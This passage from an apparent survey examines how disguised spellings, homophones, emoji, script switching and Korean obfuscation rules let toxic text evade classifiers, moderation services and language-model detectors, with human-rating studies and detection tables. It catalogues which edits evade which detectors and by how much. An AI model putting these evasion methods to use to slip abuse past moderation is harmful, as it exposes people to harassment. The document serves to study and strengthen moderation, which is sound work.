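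Whether a text looks human-written matters less for abuse than for deception. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that altered text is not a relevant threat if it looks unnatural. This is convincing for phishing emails, which work only if the reader trusts them, but an insult doesn't depend on trust. The target of "you i.d.i.o.t" can see that someone altered the word and is insulted anyway. Looking human is not part of label preservation, but it does help an attacker who posts in bulk, because moderators can remove text that is obviously machine-made. This is why Le and colleagues care about it.

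Some studies measure harmfulness and naturalness separately. *Harder to Defend* (2026) rewrote toxic Chinese text to make the abuse implicit, then disguised the characters. Annotators scored each quality on its own five-point scale. The finished text averaged 3.97 for harmfulness, but the paper found that disguising the characters made the text less fluent, a difference that a single question about quality would have hidden.

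### ANTHRO's reader studies

Le and colleagues ran ANTHRO and TextBugger against a BERT classifier on 200 comments and kept those for which both programs produced a version that the classifier misclassified. Readers saw each original comment with its two altered versions and chose the version that better preserved its meaning. In a separate task, they chose the version that a person was more likely to have written. They could also answer that they couldn't decide.

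One group of readers were experienced crowd workers in North America, and the other were professional annotators used to labelling toxic text. Both groups also compared TextBugger with the combined attack. The table shows how often they preferred the new attack to TextBugger. The percentages come from the paper, and the counts in brackets are the ones that fit its test statistics.

| Question and attack | Crowd workers | Professional annotators |
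|---|---|---|
| Meaning, ANTHRO | 82% (40 of 49) | 75% (33 of 44) |
| Meaning, combined attack | 64% (30 of 47) | 68% (28 of 41) |
| Human-written, ANTHRO | 71% (34 of 48) | 70% (35 of 50) |
| Human-written, combined attack | 70% (33 of 47) | 73% (35 of 48) |

Readers clearly preferred ANTHRO's spellings on both questions. They said that "stuupid" looked like a typo but "sutpid" did not, and some searched Reddit to see whether people used a spelling. The combined attack did less well on meaning, and 30 choices out of 47 is barely distinguishable from chance. Le and colleagues suggest that a single bad edit from TextBugger can spoil a sentence's meaning, and that a few of ANTHRO's spellings can make the whole sentence look human-written.

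According to the paper's summary, ANTHRO beats TextBugger by over 50% in preserving meaning and by 40% in human likeness. Both percentages are relative to an even split in readers' preferences. On average, readers preferred ANTHRO's version for its meaning about 78% of the time, which is 57% more than half. This doesn't mean that ANTHRO's texts keep 50% more of their meaning.

Readers' preference for one altered version over another also can't establish that the preferred version is still toxic. They could have picked the one closer to the original even if both had lost the insult, and if both had kept it, they might have picked the tidier spelling. Nobody in either group rated how toxic the altered comments were.

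### NoisyHate's crowd check

For NoisyHate, Ye and colleagues replaced the most influential word in each toxic comment with a spelling from ANTHRO, which produced 2,120 sentences. They asked five crowd workers to compare each altered sentence with the clean one, after first clicking on the altered word as an attention check. Removing the tasks in which workers clicked on the wrong word left 1,707 sentences, of which 1,339 (78.4%) were rated highly enough to keep.

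The rejection rate depended on the type of edit. The workers rejected more than 30% of abbreviations, such as "stupd", and more than 30% of words with special characters, such as "5tupid" or "st*pid". They rejected only 11.2% of words in which capitals add a second meaning, such as "repubLIEcans". Ye and colleagues explain that abbreviations and special characters remove letters, which makes the original word harder to recognize.

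That explanation fits "stupd" better than "5tupid", which almost anyone could read. The wording of the question may explain some of the rejections. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the altered word could replace the clean one, which the question explained as being able to "evade hate speech detection systems with similar meaning/sound, but different spellings". A worker who read "5tupid" easily but expected any filter to catch it could reasonably have rated it low.

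The high acceptance of "repubLIEcans" is also hard to interpret, because the capitals add an insult. Workers who accepted it as a substitute were not judging whether the two sentences were equally toxic. The dataset's toxicity labels all come from ratings of the original comments, and nobody rated the altered sentences for toxicity. Perspective's measured accuracy on the disguised words therefore depends on every original label still being right for the altered sentence.

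### Readers who see the original are told the answer

Both studies showed readers the clean sentence next to the altered one. Someone who has just read "stupid" will easily recognize it in "stpd", but forum readers see only the altered version. The studies therefore probably overestimate how easily forum readers can recognize altered words.

Showing readers the original beside the altered text can also make them stricter, because they notice small changes in tone or wording that they would otherwise miss. Dyrmishi and colleagues found signs of this in their study of film and service reviews. Participants who saw an altered review alone gave it the correct label 72% of the time. When they saw the altered and original reviews side by side, they rated how well the meaning had survived at only 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4. Preserving the whole meaning is a harder test than preserving the label,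 so showing the original could bias the result in either direction.

Eger and colleagues avoided the problem in their test of VIPER, because their six readers saw only the altered sentence. The readers made copying mistakes even with unaltered sentences, reproducing 72.5% of them exactly, compared with 75% of sentences with simple accents. Substitutes chosen only for their shape were harder to read, because they could turn one letter into another, such as h into b, or change a digit.

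The readers recovered at least 93% of characters, but their recovery rate for whole words may be lower. If the mistakes fell at random, readers would recover a five-letter insult intact about 70% of the time (0.93⁵). The mistakes probably cluster in a few difficult words, so the true figure is likely to be higher. More recently, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* reported a human recognition rate above 86% for the harmful content in its altered texts. Neither result measures how offensive the altered text is.

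### Toxicity ratings without the original in view

Kurita and colleagues came closest to testing label preservation directly. They took 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, and made an altered version of each. The edits included scrambled letters, lookalike characters and near-miss spellings. Ten native English speakers each rated the toxicity of 80 comments, so every version received two ratings. No reader saw both versions of a comment.

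The original received a higher average toxicity rating than the altered version in 28 cases (14%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Kurita and colleagues conclude that their edits are unlikely to remove the toxicity for human readers. The design suits the question, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate loss. The attack alters words associated with toxicity, and the 100 harmless comments would contain few of them. If all 28 comments whose rating fell were toxic, more than a quarter of the toxic comments seemed less toxic after the edits. The study also gives one result for all the edits together, so it can't show whether scrambling lowers perceived toxicity more than lookalikes do.

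A much larger test gave a less favourable result. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collected texts that fine-tuned transformers misclassified after twelve attack programs, including DeepWordBug, TextBugger and VIPER, had altered them. Crowd workers saw 5,581 of the altered texts one at a time, and five workers rated each text from 1 to 5. A toxic label counted as preserved if the median rating was above 3.

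| Texts | Labels preserved |
|---|---|
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 81.2% |
| Toxic comments in the Hatebase dataset | 80.7% |
| Toxic comments on news sites | 81.3% |
| Film reviews and climate tweets, three datasets | 48.3% to 52.4% |

About one in five apparently successful attacks on toxic comments therefore failed the label-preservation condition. The edits may not have caused every failure, because people disagree about toxicity and some of these comments might have had a median rating of 3 or less before the edits. Separating that disagreement from the effect of the edits would require ratings of the originals by the same workers.

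### Replaced words and misspelled words

Several of the twelve programs replace whole words, which can change a text's meaning more than a misspelling does. Asthana and colleagues give the example of a review that calls the acting "amateurish". DeepWordBug changed the word to "aateurish", which readers can still recognize as a complaint, but another program replaced it with "enthusiastic", which reverses the meaning.

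Dyrmishi and colleagues studied word replacement in detail and included a baseline, which TCAB lacks. They showed 378 people more than 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by nine attack programs. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts as positive or negative. Word replacement therefore lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points, but the effect differed greatly between programs. People labelled reviews from two programs correctly only 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while four programs caused no significant drop.

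Changing more words made the texts look more suspicious but had no measurable effect on the labels. Participants judged 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals to be the work of a computer. They had read in the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some words, so they were looking for changes that an ordinary reader might overlook.

These results don't apply directly to edits like "id.iot", because the study included no toxic comments and left out character edits on the grounds that people notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. A review's label often depends on one or two words of praise or criticism, whereas an abusive comment may contain several insults and remain abusive after one of them changes. This could be one reason toxic comments kept their labels more often in TCAB.

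### Which edits have passed a test

The evidence for label preservation varies widely between edits.

| Edit | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters, identical-looking letters | No test needed if the screen shows the same text as before |
| Friendly hashtags | Three annotators agreed that 100 altered posts were all still abusive |
| Scrambled letters, lookalikes and near-miss spellings | Toxicity ratings without the original, for all edits together |
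| Accents and visual substitutes | Good recovery of harmless sentences |
| Repeated or missing letters, special characters, capitals | Ratings as substitutes, with the original in view |
| Removed spaces | No reader tests in the papers that introduced or repeated the attack |

The evidence that altered text stays toxic to human readers is strongest for invisible edits, because readers see exactly what the writer would have posted without them, as long as the site displays the characters as intended. The evidence is weakest for removing spaces, although that was among the edits most damaging to classifiers in the 2018 tests. The missing evidence matters for long comments but hardly matters for short insults, since anyone can read "youareanidiot".

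Where researchers have measured label preservation, it is easy to correct an attack success rate. Let *S* be the reported rate and *L* the share of the successful texts that people still find toxic:

corrected success rate = *S* × *L*

TextBugger's success rate on Perspective was 60.1% in 2018. If 81% of its successful texts kept their label, as in TCAB, the corrected rate would be about 49%. If people would have called only 90% of the unaltered comments toxic, the edits would account only for the drop from 90% to 81%, and the corrected rate would be about 54%. Both rates are illustrative, because TCAB's figure comes from other classifiers and a mixture of attacks, but they suggest that losses of this size would only partly reduce Perspective's measured weakness in 2018.

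Comparisons between attacks are less reliable. On Wikipedia comments in TCAB, TextFooler, a word-replacing program, succeeded 82% of the time and DeepWordBug 79%. Across all six datasets, the share of labels preserved ranged from 61% to 74%, depending on the attack. If the two programs differed that much in label preservation, counting only successes that preserved the label could reverse their order.

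A search program also tends to select edits that damage the meaning. The score can fall because the classifier no longer recognises the insult or because the insult is gone. If "dub" lowers the score more than "dumm" does, the program selects "dub", whether or not readers still understand it. Good results for random edits, such as VIPER's, therefore don't show that readers would still find a search's output toxic. To test that, readers who haven't seen the originals have to judge whether the texts that got past the classifier are toxic.

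## Transliteration, mixed languages and switched scripts

English has a standard spelling for nearly every word, so a developer can treat "idiiot" as a misspelling of "idiot" and try to correct it. In many other languages, people can correctly write the same word in several ways. A toxicity classifier trained on one of these ways of writing may miss abuse written in another, whether or not the writer meant to hide it.

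### More than one way to write a word

Hindi is usually written in Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters without any agreed spelling. The word अच्छा ("good") may appear as "accha", "acha" or "achha". A classifier trained mostly on one spelling receives an unfamiliar sequence of tokens for the others, as it would for a typo.

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation. A writer can replace the second character of 发言 ("to speak") with 盐 ("salt"), because both are pronounced *yán*, and a reader can recover the word by sounding it out. Because 盐 is a common character, the tokenizer should not produce an unknown token, but the character it passes on has an irrelevant meaning. Chinese also has two character sets. "Happy", for example, is 乐 in the simplified characters of mainland China and 樂 in the traditional characters of Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau.

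Korean writes each syllable as a block of letters. The first block of 야구 ("baseball") consists of ㅇ and ㅑ, which look like a Latin O and F, so Korean readers can read "OF구" as 야구. Because Unicode gives every complete block its own code, changing even one letter in a block produces a different character.

### Hindi in two scripts

In *HateCheckHIn*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2022) wrote 5,884 short Hindi test sentences, of which 1,130 switch scripts or mix Hindi with English. In December 2021 they tested Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5, and two copies of multilingual BERT that they had fine-tuned on different sets of tweets. The table shows the share of hateful sentences that each classifier detected.

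| How the sentence is written | Perspective | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 70% | 69% | 53% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 25% | 0% | 59% |
| Hindi in Devanagari, slur in Latin letters | 19% | 33% | 34% |
| Hindi in Latin letters, slur in Devanagari | 9% | 0% | 59% |
| English in Devanagari | 24% | 13% | 1% |
| English and Hindi, each in its own script | 66% | 49% | 47% |
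| English and Hindi, both in Latin letters | 46% | 5% | 65% |

The first BERT copy missed every hateful sentence in Latin-letter Hindi, although it caught 77% of those with leetspeak in Devanagari. Its ability to handle misspellings evidently did not carry over to a change of script. Multilingual BERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia, whose Hindi edition uses Devanagari, so its pre-training data probably contained little Hindi in Latin letters.

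The low detection rates in the slur rows are only partly due to the change of script. When the whole sentence was in Devanagari, Perspective caught only 32% of sentences with slurs, and the two BERT copies caught 36% and 34%. Writing only the slur in Latin letters lowered Perspective's rate by about 12 percentage points and barely changed the rates of the BERT copies. The last two rows isolate the effect of script better, because their sentences differ mainly in how the Hindi half is written. In that comparison, Perspective's detection rate fell by 20 percentage points.

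The second BERT copy did better on Latin-letter Hindi than on Devanagari, which is harder to explain. Its training tweets may have included more Latin-letter Hindi, or it may have flagged text unlike its training data. Das and colleagues can't separate these explanations because all 1,130 of their mixed-language and switched-script sentences are hateful, so a program that flagged everything in Latin-letter Hindi would score 100% on it.

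Jigsaw introduced its byte-reading model in the same month as this test and later published scores for code-switched comments, so the results in the Perspective column may come from a model that Jigsaw was about to replace.

### Attacks on code-mixed text

Basak and Das (2021), in *AdvCodeMix*, automated this kind of edit. Their program respells words by sound and transliterates words in code-mixed sentences. It never substitutes synonyms, so it avoids the main way word-replacement attacks change meaning. They attacked sentiment classifiers, so their results are only indirect evidence about toxicity classifiers.

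*Elevating Code-mixed Text Handling through Auditory Information of Words* (2023) uses similar phonetic edits against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of code-mixed text, and proposes to make such models more robust by training them on how words sound. The method aims both to classify attacked texts correctly and to handle the spelling variation in real code-mixed writing. These goals overlap because either an attack program or someone typing normally could write "acha" for "accha".

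### Chinese homophones, emoji and split characters

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, disguised 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive. In one version they replaced about 30% of the characters with homophones, and in another they replaced words with emoji. Where no emoji matched a word's meaning, they used one that matched its sound, such as a plant emoji for a swear word that sounds like the Chinese word for "grass".

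The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive text. All four language models date from 2024 or earlier and were given instructions in Chinese.

| Model | Original | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen1.5, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

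These losses are modest, and the models were sometimes right by accident. GPT-4o, for example, called one disguised sentence offensive but misunderstood it, while two Chinese-speaking students reconstructed the original.

Xiao and colleagues also tried adding pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin, because a homophone has the same pinyin as the character it replaces. They report that this lowered every model's performance on sentences disguised with homophones, but in their figures GPT-4o improved slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions. That gain may be chance, because GPT-4o scored 0.741 on pinyin versions of the original sentences and 0.723 on pinyin versions of the disguised ones, which should have been the same text. Adding pinyin also lowered its score on undisguised text from 0.80 to 0.76.

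A year later, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, found much larger losses. They tested eight edits on nine language models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Four native speakers checked the altered texts, and the team discarded any that scored below 3 out of 5 for readability. The table shows the nine models' average detection rates with Chinese instructions.

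| Edit | Harmless example | Toxic texts detected | Mean readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86% | – |
| Traditional characters | 乐 → 樂 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Full pinyin | 汉 → han | 79% | 4.4 |
| Reordered characters | 计算 → 算计 | 77% | 3.8 |
| Emoji | 狗 ("dog") → 🐶 | 74% | 3.9 |
| Split characters | 精 → 米青 | 69% | 3.5 |
| Similar-looking characters | 比 → 此 | 69% | 3.7 |
| First letters of the pinyin | 生日 → sr | 57% | 3.5 |
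| Homophones | 发言 → 发盐 | 51% | 4.2 |

Homophones did the most damage and were still easier to read than most of the other edits. Reducing words to initials did nearly as much damage, but some of those misses are excusable. For example, "sr" can stand for *shengri* ("birthday") or *sha ren* ("to kill someone"), and a human reader would also need context to tell which.

Homophones cut GPT-4o's detection rate from 81% to 49%, whereas its macro F1 fell by only 0.07 in the 2024 test. The two results use different measures, and the studies also chose which words to edit differently. Xiao and colleagues replaced any keywords that appeared in a general dictionary, while Yang and colleagues had a language model find the toxic words and then altered those.

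The language of the instructions affected detection about as much as some of the edits did. GPT-4o detected an average of 73% of the altered texts with Chinese instructions and 44% with English ones.

### Indirect abuse and altered characters in *Harder to Defend*

More recent models also miss much disguised Chinese abuse, but altered characters are only a small part of the reason. *Harder to Defend*, published in May 2026, generated toxic replies to Chinese discussion topics in three stages. The first model wrote fairly direct abuse. Further training rewarded it for implicit abuse that a detector missed. Finally, smaller models altered characters in the implicit replies.

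The paper tested two commercial moderation services and five language models as detectors. Its attack success rates count every toxic text that a detector classifies as safe after the attack, including replies the detector had already missed before any character was changed.

| Stage | All seven detectors | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct abuse | 59.5% | 53.6% |
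| Implicit abuse | 68.4% | 64.1% |
| Implicit abuse with altered characters | 69.5% | 65.5% |

The paper breaks down the last stage for the four language models in the right-hand column. These models missed 64.1% of the implicit replies before any character changed. They missed 68.1% with homophones, 65.2% with traditional characters, 65.0% with reordered characters and 63.6% with emoji. Homophones therefore added 4 percentage points, traditional and reordered characters added about 1 point each, and emoji made the abuse slightly easier to detect. About nine tenths of the total rise came from making the abuse implicit.

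An example from the paper suggests why altered characters added so little. One implicit reply says that someone isn't discussing the issue but only showing everyone what useless talk looks like. The homophone version changes the word for "talk" to 发盐, but the original reply contained no insulting word to hide. In another example, the program replaces the character for "female" in a remark about hiring a pretty student, so the text now refers to a student surnamed Lü. Many readers would no longer notice that the remark is about women.

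Even the nine-tenths figure is approximate, because the texts differ between stages. The generator produced 725 confirmed toxic replies in the first stage and 1,055 in the second. Measuring the effect of indirectness precisely would require direct and implicit versions of the same insults.

### KOTOX: seventeen ways to disguise Korean

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced KOTOX, a dataset that pairs toxic and neutral Korean sentences with disguised versions of both. The rules for disguising the sentences imitate writing that specialists in Korean found on travel and map sites such as Agoda, Booking.com and Google Maps. One phrase they collected means "so that only Koreans can recognise it", which suggests that some reviewers wanted to shut out foreign readers or translation software rather than get past a toxicity filter.

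| Class | Rules | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 한국인 여러분 ("Koreans, everyone") → 헌쿡인 열어분 |
| Appearance | 3 | 야구 ("baseball") → OF구 |
| Transliteration | 3 | 공부 망했어요 ("my studying went badly") → Gongbu mang했어요 |
| Order and spacing | 2 | 외국여행 ("a trip abroad") → 외여국행 |
| Added symbols | 1 | hearts and brackets around words |

The sound rules replace or insert a consonant or vowel within a syllable, or move a final consonant into the next syllable. The appearance rules include rotation, which turns a word upside down. The word for "tears", 눈물, still forms two valid syllables when rotated this way. One transliteration rule translates a Korean phrase into English or Japanese and then spells the translation in Korean letters, so "don't go" becomes 돈트 고.

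The team started from 7,555 existing pairs of toxic and neutral sentences and kept 2,294 after checking them by hand. A program then made three disguised versions of each pair, using two, three and four rules, for a total of 6,882 pairs.

#### Detecting the disguised abuse

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three existing toxicity classifiers on clean text, disguised text or both. The table gives F1 scores on clean and disguised test sentences.

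| Training text | HateBERT: clean / disguised | RoBERTa: clean / disguised | XLM-R: clean / disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Korean fine-tuning | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.79 / 0.57 |
| Clean | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.54 |
| Disguised | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Both | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.88 |

Training on clean Korean left all three models vulnerable to disguised text. Training on disguised text closed most of the gap for RoBERTa and XLM-R and about half of it for HateBERT, and none got worse on clean text. The neutral test sentences carry the same disguises as the toxic ones, so a model could not have scored this well by labelling every odd spelling as toxic.

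XLM-R's fall from 0.95 to 0.54 is the largest drop, but also the least reliable. The paper gives a standard deviation of 47.56 points around the mean of 95.06, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The other two models' losses, 0.11 and 0.22, are more reliable estimates. The test also used the same 17 rules as the training data, so the gains don't show how the classifiers would handle text disguised in other ways.

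A HateBERT model trained on clean text had an F1 of 0.70 on text disguised with two rules and 0.63 on text disguised with four. After training on all three levels of disguise, it scored 0.72 on both.

#### Restoring and rewriting the text

In the second task, a language model had to restore a disguised neutral sentence. One measure of success was chrF, which compares runs of characters in the output and the original on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored 42 without examples and 53 with five. Three smaller models scored 21 or less with five examples and between 34 and 40 after fine-tuning. Three native speakers averaged 82 on 500 test sentences, so people could still read most of what the models failed to recover.

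The fine-tuned models rarely left odd characters in their output. Instead, they produced fluent Korean with the wrong meaning, such as "delicious" for "spicy taste". They also tended to treat Korean written in Latin letters as code-mixed English and translate it. On 144 real disguised reviews, their chrF scores dropped to between 22 and 31, although training on KOTOX still helped.

In the third task, sanitization, the model has to restore a disguised toxic sentence and make it harmless in one step. Perspective scored the output of fine-tuned models at only 4% to 6% for toxicity. But Lee and colleagues found that 80% of the sentences from one of these models were closer to the toxic original than to the harmless reference. Perspective may have missed much of the remaining abuse, so its low scores are weak evidence that the rewriting worked. A site that published such output could make a disguised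 insult easier to read.

### Languages with few tests

Hindi, Chinese and Korean are comparatively well studied. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted a set of English hate-speech tests to ten languages and replaced some of the spelling tests for scripts they didn't suit. The Arabic set includes Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters and digits, and the Mandarin set includes pinyin.

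*SGHateCheck* (2024) did the same for the languages of Singapore. It tests omitted letters and leetspeak in Singlish, the local form of English, and pinyin in Mandarin. But it leaves out spelling variation in Malay and Tamil to simplify translation, although many people also write Tamil in Latin letters online.

*SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. One passage in the paper lists spelling tests for three of these languages, but another mentions disguised text only for Singlish and Mandarin. Each new language has 22 kinds of test, the same number as Malay and Tamil, while Singlish has 27 and Mandarin has 25, so the new languages probably have no spelling tests either. Developers working in these languages have little labelled training data and no ready way to check whether a simple respelling evades their classifiers.

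### The burden on bilingual writers

A site could respond to these weaknesses by treating mixed languages or switched scripts as a warning sign. How well that would work depends on how much more common mixing is in abusive comments than in harmless ones. Suppose that 5% of comments on an Indian forum are abusive and that 40% of the harmless comments mix Hindi and English. If evasion raises the share to 44% among abusive comments, a mixed comment has a 5.5% chance of being abusive, compared with 5% for any comment. The rule would flag about 40% of the forum's comments and give almost no information about which ones are abusive.

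Basak and Das describe switching between two languages as natural for bilingual people, in speech and writing. Chinese writers also have innocent reasons for using unusual characters. Traditional characters are the normal script in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a rule against them would help little because they barely affected detection in the 2025 tests. Xiao and colleagues trace much of the use of homophones and emoji to keyword censorship.

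Where a writer switches script is better evidence of evasion than the switch alone. Someone who writes a whole sentence in Devanagari and only the slur in Latin letters may be trying to hide that word. But they may also be softening it or copying a common online spelling, so the switch can justify a closer look at the comment but not a higher toxicity score.

Training can introduce the same bias without anyone writing a rule. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ten examples, its detection of split characters rose from 59% to 98%, but its false alarms on harmless Chinese text rose from 3% to 31%, including one on an emoji-filled compliment to someone who runs five kilometres a day. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead raised detection to 87% and false alarms only to 4%. The fine-tuned model would still have scored higher on a test made up entirely of hateful sentences,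 like the mixed-language part of *HateCheckHIn*, because such a test doesn't measure false alarms.

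## How well fine-tuned transformers and current moderation services hold up

The word-based classifiers of 2018 could miss an insult entirely when someone changed one letter. In 2019 Kurita and colleagues found that altered letters also cut the recall of BERT, a transformer, on toxic Wikipedia comments by a third. Researchers had reason to expect better, because BERT learns before fine-tuning to predict hidden words from the words around them and might work out an altered word in the same way. Newer classifiers and commercial services still lose much of their accuracy when someone alters the right words.

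### When context can replace a damaged word

Context can help a classifier flag a comment containing an altered insult in two ways. The comment may contain other abuse, as in "You are an id.iot, nobody wants you here and I hope you get fired", which is hostile even without the altered word. The surrounding words can also narrow down what the altered word means. In "only a complete id.iot would believe this", nearly every word that could replace "id.iot" is an insult, so a classifier could give the sentence a high toxicity score without recognising the word.

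In "You are an absolute id.iot", the context helps much less. It shows that the writer is judging someone, but the obscured word could just as well be "angel" or "legend". If the whole comment is "id.iot", there is no context, and the classifier has to recognise the word from its fragments, which it can probably do only if its training comments contained similar spellings.

Even a long comment gives the classifier little more than a topic and a tone if someone has disguised every insult in it.

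### HateCheck's short sentences

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers on short sentences, where context helps least. Its 3,728 sentences average about nine words and are divided into 29 tests, five of which alter the spelling of hateful sentences. Five annotators labelled each sentence, including the altered ones, and the team removed any sentence on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. The evidence that readers still find the altered sentences hateful is therefore unusually good.

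In December 2020 and January 2021, the team tested two copies of BERT fine-tuned on different sets of tweets, Perspective's score for identity attacks (with a threshold of 0.5), and the commercial service SiftNinja. The table shows the share of hateful sentences that BERT and Perspective detected.

| Sentences | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate in normal spelling, three tests | 89–91% | 81–91% | 96–99% |
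| Swapped letters | 70% | 59% | 89% |
| Missing letters | 59% | 48% | 74% |
| Missing spaces between words | 68% | 51% | 80% |
| Spaces between letters | 44% | 38% | 74% |
| Leetspeak | 48% | 44% | 68% |

SiftNinja missed at least 90% of the explicit hate in normal spelling, so its results say little about the effect of misspellings.

Adding spaces did more harm than removing them, the reverse of what Gröndahl and colleagues found with word models in 2018. HateCheck's example of a missing space joins only two words, while the 2018 attack joined the whole comment, which may explain part of the difference. Subword tokenizers probably matter too, because they can split two joined words into known pieces but can only split "i d i o t" into single letters.

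The BERT figures may also overstate how well the models detect altered hate, because HateCheck's examples keep the normal spelling of the targeted group's name, and the first BERT copy reacted strongly to such names. It flagged 79% of neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group, a higher rate than on any of the five tests with altered hate. The second copy flagged 41% of the neutral sentences, and Perspective 16%. Perspective's detection of altered hate is therefore more convincing, although it wrongly flagged about half of HateCheck's harmless sentences overall, which were written to resemble hateful ones.

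### DynEscape: nine edits and nine detectors

Kang and colleagues published a much larger test in 2026. Their dataset, DynEscape, applies nine kinds of edit to English comments from Jigsaw's public data. They built it in four steps:

1. They drew 20,000 toxic and 20,000 non-toxic comments.
2. They compiled 5,600 words likely to influence a toxicity score. These came from lists of swear words, from words that Perspective rated as toxic or that raised its scores, and from words that appear unusually often in toxic comments.
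3. They altered 20% of the words in each comment or, for two of the nine edits, added text in front.
4. They kept only altered comments that got past a detector, such as a safety-trained version of Llama 3.

The finished test set has 1,294 comments for each kind of edit. Kang and colleagues used it to test Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and seven fine-tuned transformers. The table shows accuracy, with the range across all nine detectors in the last column.

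| Edit | Example | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | idi+ot | 77.2% | 66.2% | 51–77% |
| Repeated letters | iddiot | 64.6% | 52.2% | 50–65% |
| Swapped letters | idoit | 70.5% | 61.1% | 51–70% |
| Removed letters | idot | 60.5% | 56.5% | 52–61% |
| Lookalikes and leetspeak | id10t | 64.8% | 50.8% | 50–83% |
| Masked letters | i\*iot | 63.3% | 59.4% | 50–63% |
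| Abbreviations and slang | bite me → BTM | 50.9% | 51.0% | 50–58% |
| Authoritative introduction | "I am a scientist" in front | 66.4% | 84.5% | 54–84% |
| Distracting words | "apple earth" in front | 64.4% | 81.1% | 64–82% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 62.5% | 55–65% |

The paper also reports each detector's relative drop in accuracy from ordinary text. The last column below shows the original accuracy, calculated from that drop.

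| Detector | Average on altered text | Relative fall | Implied accuracy on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 64.7% | 25.9% | 87% |
| Detoxify, multilingual | 63.9% | 26.6% | 87% |
| Detoxify, original | 62.8% | 29.8% | 89% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 62.5% | 25.2% | 84% |
| ToxicBERT | 61.7% | 14.4% | 72% |
| DeTox | 58.5% | 28.3% | 82% |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 57.9% | 32.5% | 86% |
| ParaDetox | 55.8% | 35.8% | 87% |
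| ToxicRoBERTa | 54.7% | 34.0% | 83% |

ToxicBERT's accuracy fell the least, mainly because it was the least accurate to begin with. Four other detectors still did better on the altered comments.

#### What an accuracy near 50% means

Kang and colleagues started with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. They don't give the proportions in the finished test set, but the many scores just above 50% suggest that it is still close to balanced. On a balanced set:

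accuracy = (share of toxic comments caught + share of harmless comments passed) / 2

For OpenAI Moderation on lookalikes and leetspeak, the share of toxic comments caught and the share of harmless comments passed add up to 101.6%. If it passed every harmless comment, it caught only 1.6% of the toxic ones, and nearly all the disguised abuse would get through. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless comments, it caught 31.6% of the toxic ones, and a site using it would also block many harmless comments. Either way, it barely distinguishes toxic comments from harmless ones. The paper reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

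The relative drops in accuracy also understate the damage, because random guessing would still score 50%. Perspective's accuracy fell from about 87% to 65%, so its advantage over guessing shrank from about 37 points to 15, a loss of about three fifths.

#### Why the edits affect detectors differently

OpenAI Moderation was about as accurate on comments with harmless words added in front as on ordinary ones. It evidently still detected the abuse, so the weakness to padding that Gröndahl and colleagues described in 2018 doesn't affect every classifier. But Perspective's accuracy fell by more than 20 points with the same additions, nearly as much as it did with altered letters.

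Scores varied most on lookalike substitutions. The multilingual version of Detoxify scored 82.5% on them, and the original version scored 57.0%. The multilingual version's tokenizer may convert many unusual characters to ordinary letters before the model processes them. It would not convert the digits in "id10t", so most of these edits probably used special characters, even though the paper's examples show leetspeak.

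The poor results on abbreviations may be partly due to how obscure some of them are. The program drew on 80,600 abbreviations and slang terms from online dictionaries, and many people wouldn't recognise "BTM" as "bite me". Three master's students rated how well 50 altered comments of each type kept their meaning, and the average was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they compared each comment with its original, so they could see what "BTM" stood for, and they didn't rate toxicity.

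Detectors may differ in which edits they handle best. Perspective handled inserted symbols better than any other edit, but Lee and colleagues found that HateBERT, fine-tuned on disguised Korean, made more mistakes on them than on any other class of edit.

#### How difficult the test is

DynEscape is deliberately hard because the team kept only comments that had already fooled a detector, so its figures don't estimate how often an ordinary user's misspelling would fool one. Perspective had the highest average of the nine, even though its own scores helped select the words, which should have put it at a particular disadvantage. Kang and colleagues describe DynEscape's edits as extreme and those in NoisyHate, the dataset of human-written spellings, as milder.

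They altered the harmless comments too, so that a detector couldn't succeed by flagging every strange spelling. However, the paper doesn't explain what counted as a successful attack on a harmless comment. If they kept the harmless ones that a detector wrongly flagged, that half of the test is also unusually difficult.

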